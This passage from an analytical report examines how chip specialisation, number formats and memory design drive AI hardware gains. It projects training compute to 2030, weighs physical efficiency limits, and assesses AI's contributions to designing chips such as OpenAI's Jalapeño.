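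How much of the gain belongs to each factor is more doubtful. Dally's 16 for number formats fits the shrinking of the multipliers, but a whole chip only about doubles in speed with each halving of the bits, which gives 4 for the step from 32 to 8. One can also start from the ordinary cores, whose 32-bit speed rose 17-fold. The H100 has 6.3 times as many of them as the K20X and runs them at 2.7 times the clock speed, while drawing three times the power. Its matrix units are then 7.4 times as fast as its ordinary cores in 16-bit arithmetic. This split gives the same total:

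17 (ordinary cores) × 4 (fewer bits) × 7.4 (matrix units) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 1,000

Specialisation accounts for more than half of the increase, in orders of magnitude, in a GPU's peak inference speed between 2012 and 2022. Its share is 87% by Dally's division and 59% by this one. The 17-fold gain in ordinary cores came partly from improved manufacturing and partly from Nvidia making the chip larger and letting it use more power. Specialisation accounts for a small share of the growth in training compute because training used fewer of the short formats and most of the growth came from buying more chips.

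Peak speed has kept doubling every year since then, but fewer kinds of improvement contribute. A GB300 in 4-bit arithmetic is 7.6 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit. The change to 4 bits accounts for a factor of three, and at equal precision the GB300 is 2.5 times as fast. It also has 2.6 times as many transistors, spread over two large dies, so each transistor does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as before, and better matrix instructions no longer add any visible speed.

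### Training compute in 2030

Projecting training compute requires assumptions about how fast spending will grow and hardware will improve. The projections below start from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and cover five years of growth to mid-2030. In the table, performance per dollar either keeps rising at its recent rate of 49% a year, slows to 41% (the historical pace of Moore's law), or slows to 15% (a doubling every five years, the rate Jensen Huang gave for Moore's law in 2022). The two right-hand columns show the projected size of the largest training run in 2030.

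| Improvement per dollar | Gain in five years | If spending grows 3.5-fold a year | If spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% a year | 7.3 times | 1.9 × 10^30 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 41% a year | 5.7 times | 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 15% a year | 2 times | 5 × 10^29 FLOP | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |

The first row assumes that specialisation continues, and the other two assume that it ends. If Moore's law kept its old pace, losing all further specialisation gains would lower the total by less than a quarter and delay it by about two months. But this assumes that a dollar also buys 41% more transistors each year, and between the A100 and the H100 it bought slightly fewer. The last row is a more realistic estimate without specialisation gains. Its total is lower than the first row's by a factor of 3.7, a delay of about 11 months if spending grows 3.5-fold a year and about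 a year and a half if it doubles each year.

The columns differ by a factor of 16, far more than the rows, and the right-hand column is more plausible. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but the power they would require makes this hard to believe for the whole period. If energy efficiency rises 40% a year and training runs do not get longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute needs 3.6 times as much power every year. A cluster that drew 140 megawatts in 2025, roughly what 100,000 H100s use with cooling, would need 81 gigawatts by 2030. In the right-hand column, it would need about 6 gigawatts at the same efficiency gain. Europe 2031 estimates that all the world's AI data centres together had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Spending could also run into limits if current trends continue, since the cost of a $500 million run would grow to more than $260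 billion.

<br>

Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training could raise any of these totals by up to a factor of two, because Epoch AI's measure includes little of the gain from shorter formats. Hardware will also matter more once spending growth slows. If spending grew only 2% a year, as Aschenbrenner expects for the 2030s, and hardware followed Moore's law, better hardware would supply about 95% of the growth in compute. The end of specialisation would then be much more noticeable than today.

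### Hardware's part in the falling cost of inference

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of computation. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. If hardware gives 49% more performance per dollar each year, its share of that fall is log 1.49 / log 13, or 16%, and the remaining factor of roughly nine has to come from better models, better software and lower profit margins. If hardware improves by 30% a year, its share is 10%.

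In one example from Roodman and Bye, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents per question to 0.04 cents. Hardware improving at 49% a year would have cut the cost by a factor of only 1.8 in that time.

How fast costs fall depends on the task and on how long ago a model first reached a given score. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year, and hardware's share of the decline rises to about a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to economic forces as well as to hardware and algorithms. At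 those rates, hardware's share would be 17 to 25%.

These shares may be too low, because peak FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference performance. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Nvidia systems running a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 has specifications up to 1.5 times as good and costs 1.2 times as much per hour, so it should do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. At its best setting, it did 2.31 times as much. Its larger memory let the operator divide the model among the chips in a way that did not fit on the GB200.

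Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows a similar pattern worldwide. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for this work. Multiplying that by the 49% gain per dollar implies that hardware made inference about 2.6 times cheaper in a year, which raises its share of a 13-fold fall in cost to 38%. This estimate is generous because the 1.8-fold and 49% gains cover different years and both include some of the benefit of 4-bit arithmetic.

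By 2030, performance per dollar would rise 7.3-fold at the recent rate and twofold at the slow one, a difference of about 3.7 times. The cost of a given benchmark score, falling 13-fold a year, drops by about that factor in six months.

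## What gains remain once chips are specialised

Nvidia's GB300 does no more 8-bit arithmetic per transistor than the H100 did three years earlier. *The accelerator wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) had predicted such a limit. It argued that there are only so many good ways to map a computation onto a given number of transistors, and that once designers have found them, a specialised chip can improve only as fast as its transistors do.

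### The accelerator wall

To measure how close designers were to this limit, Fuchs and Wentzlaff split each chip's improvement into two factors:

design gain = total gain / gain from transistors

A model based on the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs estimates the gain from transistors. It uses a chip's manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power limit to predict how much work its transistors could do. If a new chip is 12 times as fast as an old one and the model predicts a factor of 10 from transistors, the remaining factor of 1.2 came from design.

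| Task and type of chip | Total gain in speed | Design gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, ASICs (per unit of area) | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| Video decoding, ASICs | 64 times | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
| Video games, GPUs | 4–6 times | 0.95–1.4 times |
| AlexNet image recognition, FPGAs | 24 times | Up to 6 times |

Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed calculation, so it suits a specialised chip ideally. The first mining ASICs did roughly a thousand times as much work per unit of area as a CPU. But that jump happened only once, and later ASICs improved almost entirely through better transistors. Design helped much more in image recognition on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Researchers were still finding better algorithms for that task, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the gains to level off as the field matured.

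They also simulated specialised circuits for 16 tasks. Most of the extra speed came from adding parallel units and most of the energy savings from smaller transistors, both of which require better manufacturing.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff then projected how much each type of chip could still improve, including the last gains from transistors. They expected improvements of 1.4 to 2.5 times for games on GPUs, 2.1 to 3.4 times for image recognition on FPGAs, and 3 to 130 times for video decoding. These projections are out of date because Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at the 5-nanometre process, and Rubin and Jalapeño already use a 3-nanometre one. The study also included no chips with tensor cores, so it leaves out the fourfold gain from them.

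The method is still useful. For the step from the H100's 8-bit arithmetic to the GB300's 4-bit arithmetic, it gives a design gain of 2.9, nearly all of which comes from the shorter format. This calculation is cruder than theirs because it ignores clock speed and power, but the result fits their claim that design gains come in one-time jumps.

John Hennessy, who had made the case for specialised chips with David Patterson in 2018, expressed a similar view in a January 2026 talk. He said that the first decade of such chips was nearly over and that the easy gains were "largely harvested". He expected progress to continue, but thought it would now take new algorithms, models, chip architectures and manufacturing technology, designed together.

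### The physical ceiling

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how far the energy efficiency of ordinary chips could ever rise in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all digital chips. The estimate adds up the energy that one 4-bit operation needs for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

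For each quantity, they chose a range of values that future chips might reach.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance of the wires | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads per metre |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

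The first row starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released when a computer erases a bit. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times that energy to store a bit reliably. The second row starts from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in any operation. The upper end allows for control circuits and other overhead.

With every quantity at the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules. When Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu drew values at random from the ranges, the average ceiling was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. The true value could easily be five times higher or lower. They put the H100 a factor of 207 below the ceiling. The chips of 2026 are no closer:

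| Chip | Peak 4-bit operations per joule | Factor below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 440 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 240–310 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 1.9 × 10^13 | 245 |

The gap has not narrowed because of how they treated number formats. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so they estimated its 4-bit efficiency by multiplying its 16-bit efficiency by 16, assuming that energy falls with the square of the number of bits. This is roughly true of a multiplier, but a whole chip saves less.

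If energy efficiency keeps rising by 30 to 40% a year, chips will take another 16 to 21 years to achieve the remaining 245-fold improvement. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop progress by 2030. But much of that improvement depends on smaller transistors, shorter wires and lower voltages, which specialisation alone cannot provide.

The H100's transistor count gives a rough idea of how much could still be gained from better design. Even if only a third of its transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as bare multipliers would need. A perfectly specialised chip might remove most of this overhead, but it would cut energy use by less than a factor of ten, because transistors that do not switch use very little energy.

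### Shortening the path to memory

The ceiling excludes the energy of reading external memory, where designers have the most room to improve inference. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, put the power of an HBM4 stack at 40 watts for a bandwidth of 1,638 billion bytes per second. That is 3 picojoules per bit, or 12 for a 4-bit weight. Jalapeño uses about 0.05 picojoules per 4-bit operation at its peak, so reading one weight takes as much energy as about 230 operations.

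Ma and Patterson of Google left arithmetic out of their proposals because they consider it relatively easy to add, but memory is getting harder to improve. The price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper. Quadrupling the capacity of a single memory die used to take three to six years and now takes more than ten.

Several of their proposals bring memory and arithmetic closer together.

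| Approach | Estimated gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on the bottom die of an HBM stack | 2–3 times less power at the same bandwidth | Cooling |
| Processing near memory, on a separate die | 2–5 times the bandwidth per watt | Less bandwidth per watt than processing in memory |
| Processing in memory, on the same die | 5–10 times the bandwidth per watt | Software has to split the model into pieces of 32–64 MB |
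| Flash memory stacked like HBM | 10 times the capacity | Slow to start reading, and wears out with rewriting |

These estimates overlap, so one cannot multiply them. For example, putting arithmetic on the bottom die is a form of processing near memory. Ma and Patterson prefer separate dies for data centres, even though processing in memory saves more energy, because arithmetic circuits made in a memory factory are slower and less efficient. Processing in memory also splits a model into small pieces that have to exchange results constantly. With separate dies, each piece can be about a thousand times larger.

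The effect on a whole chip is smaller than it appears from the table. At 3 picojoules per bit, reading memory at Jalapeño's full 15.4 trillion bytes per second takes about 375 watts. If the chip draws its rated 700 watts while doing so, a two- to threefold cut in the power used for memory would let it generate 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens per watt. Even a tenfold cut would give only 1.9 times as many, because the other 325 watts would remain.

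Stacking also makes a chip harder to cool, since heat from the lower dies has to pass through the upper ones. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic at a low clock speed and voltage, which would do little harm in decode because the arithmetic units mostly wait for data. A chip built this way would be poor at training and prefill. It would be more specialised than today's GPUs but could still run any language model.

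Flash would reduce the number of chips an operator needs. A flash stack could hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for HBM4, so a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would fit into one stack instead of eleven. But flash would use up to twice as much power for the same bandwidth, and it could not hold the constantly changing key-value cache. Reading all the weights from a single stack would take 0.3 seconds. Flash is therefore best suited to mixture-of-experts models with few users, which read only a small part of their weights for each token.

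Ma and Patterson also propose networks with shorter delays, for example by adding up the chips' results inside the network switches, but they don't estimate the gain. When they wrote, no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for running language models, but Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's Jalapeño now use such networks. The most extreme way to shorten the path to memory is to build the weights into the chip's wiring, as Taalas does.

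### Links, voltage and sparsity

Sending a bit from one chip to another over electrical wires takes 1 to 10 picojoules, as much energy as 20 to 190 of Jalapeño's 4-bit operations. One alternative is to stack the chips. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Broadcom's newest stacking method, which places the dies' circuit sides face to face, cuts the power used by the links between them to a tenth of that in its older method. Optical links save energy over longer distances because light loses little strength in a fibre, but converting signals to light and back also takes energy. Google and Huawei already use optical links between racks. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu excluded these links from their ceiling, so it does not show how much energy they could save.

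Lower voltage could bring a larger gain. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Running them at 0.5 volts would halve the energy they use, and running them at 0.2 would cut it by a factor of 12. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it switches so slowly that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. For a 16-bit multiplier, the best compromise is about 0.2 volts. Other researchers cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, because a chip also needs enough current to work at a useful speed.

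If Etched's description of its low-voltage circuits is accurate, they would run below 0.35 volts. The practical minimum would then be lower than those researchers thought, and Etched would already have achieved a factor of four of the possible saving.

Sparsity is likely to add less, especially in decode. When two of every four weights are zero, the chip still has to store the positions of the other two, which takes two bits each. Four 4-bit weights then take 12 bits instead of 16, so decode can run at most 1.33 times as fast. With 16-bit weights the limit was 1.78 times, so shorter number formats have already reduced the gain from sparsity.

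### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

AI may find designs that engineers would miss, which is another reason to doubt that gains will run out. The most prominent test so far is OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It said this was probably the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC, and credited its own models, Broadcom's engineers and close cooperation between its hardware and software teams.

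According to ServeTheHome, the nine months began only with the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's circuits, and OpenAI already had the concept for the architecture by late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Futurum Group considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a chip of this kind. By that standard OpenAI saved perhaps two to eight months, which is impressive for a first chip but less dramatic than the nine-month figure suggests.

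Most of the AI's work was repetitive. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said engineers ran hundreds of AI agents overnight. The agents checked the design for errors, tried to make signals arrive on time and looked for ways to save area. They read the design software's logs, worked out what had gone wrong, adjusted the settings and tried again.

AI also improved the circuits themselves. Shan and colleagues report that it made the matrix units 10% smaller and the vector units 8% smaller, and that both became faster and used less power. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) cites an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that engineers had already optimised these components before the model searched for better combinations of parameters.

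Shrinking one component by 10% saves only a small part of the whole chip. Arithmetic took up 39% of the area of Google's second TPU. If Jalapeño is similar, the AI freed about 4% of the chip, which is what Moore's law at its historical pace provides in six weeks.

AI produced larger gains in software. OpenAI found that AI-written programs for selected parts of the GPT-OSS model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as those written by its human experts. The whole model would speed up by less, but operators can get such gains without making a new chip.

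### Other AI design systems

Nvidia has used AI in chip design for longer. TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits* describes a system that learned by trial and error to arrange logic gates. Its circuits were 25% smaller than those from standard design software and just as fast. But the H100 came out in 2022, so measurements of progress since then already include AI-designed circuits, and they show no sudden jump in arithmetic per transistor.

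*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* (2026) gives an example of AI saving time. Whenever Nvidia adopts a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard building blocks, such as logic gates. This used to take eight engineers about ten months. An AI system now does it overnight on a single GPU, with results at least as good as the engineers'.

Google uses a learning system called AlphaChip to arrange components on its TPUs. A better arrangement shortens the wires, which saves energy, but the chip still performs the same operations. Other researchers have disputed whether AlphaChip does better than commercial software.

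Newer systems take on more of the design process. The start-up Verkoran reported in April 2026 that its AI agents had designed a complete CPU from a 219-word specification. In simulation, the CPU was about as fast as a cheap Intel chip from 2011, and nobody has manufactured it. In November OpenAI described tests in which its models improved processor cores, designed one from a specification and worked on AMD hardware. Nvidia's Bill Dally said in March that designing a whole GPU from a prompt was still a distant goal.

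### Better chips or sooner ones

So far AI has done more to speed up chip design than to improve the chips, but releasing a chip sooner makes it more competitive. At the rate Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are getting faster, a chip released eight months earlier competes with chips that are slower by a factor of 1.4, which is a much larger advantage than saving 4% of the chip's area.

Faster design can also lead to better chips if engineers use the time saved to try more ideas. OpenAI made major changes to Jalapeño up to the day it froze the RTL. The revision that followed does about 25% more work per watt.

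Factories limit how much time AI can save. Shan and colleagues' production forecast implies that even if AI had cut Jalapeño's design time to zero, the chips would still need about two years from tape-out to reach data centres in large numbers. Futurum Group adds that OpenAI relied on packaging technology that Broadcom had spent a decade developing, so a company without such a partner would probably take longer.

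Faster design supports Aschenbrenner's forecast by helping companies find and use the remaining specialisation gains before 2030. But it also works against the forecast by making narrower chips worthwhile. A chip for one model loses less of its useful life to development and costs less to design, although its photomasks cost the same. AI would have to find much better architectures to prove him wrong about what happens after chips are specialised, and its published successes are mostly improvements of 10 to 30% in individual circuits.
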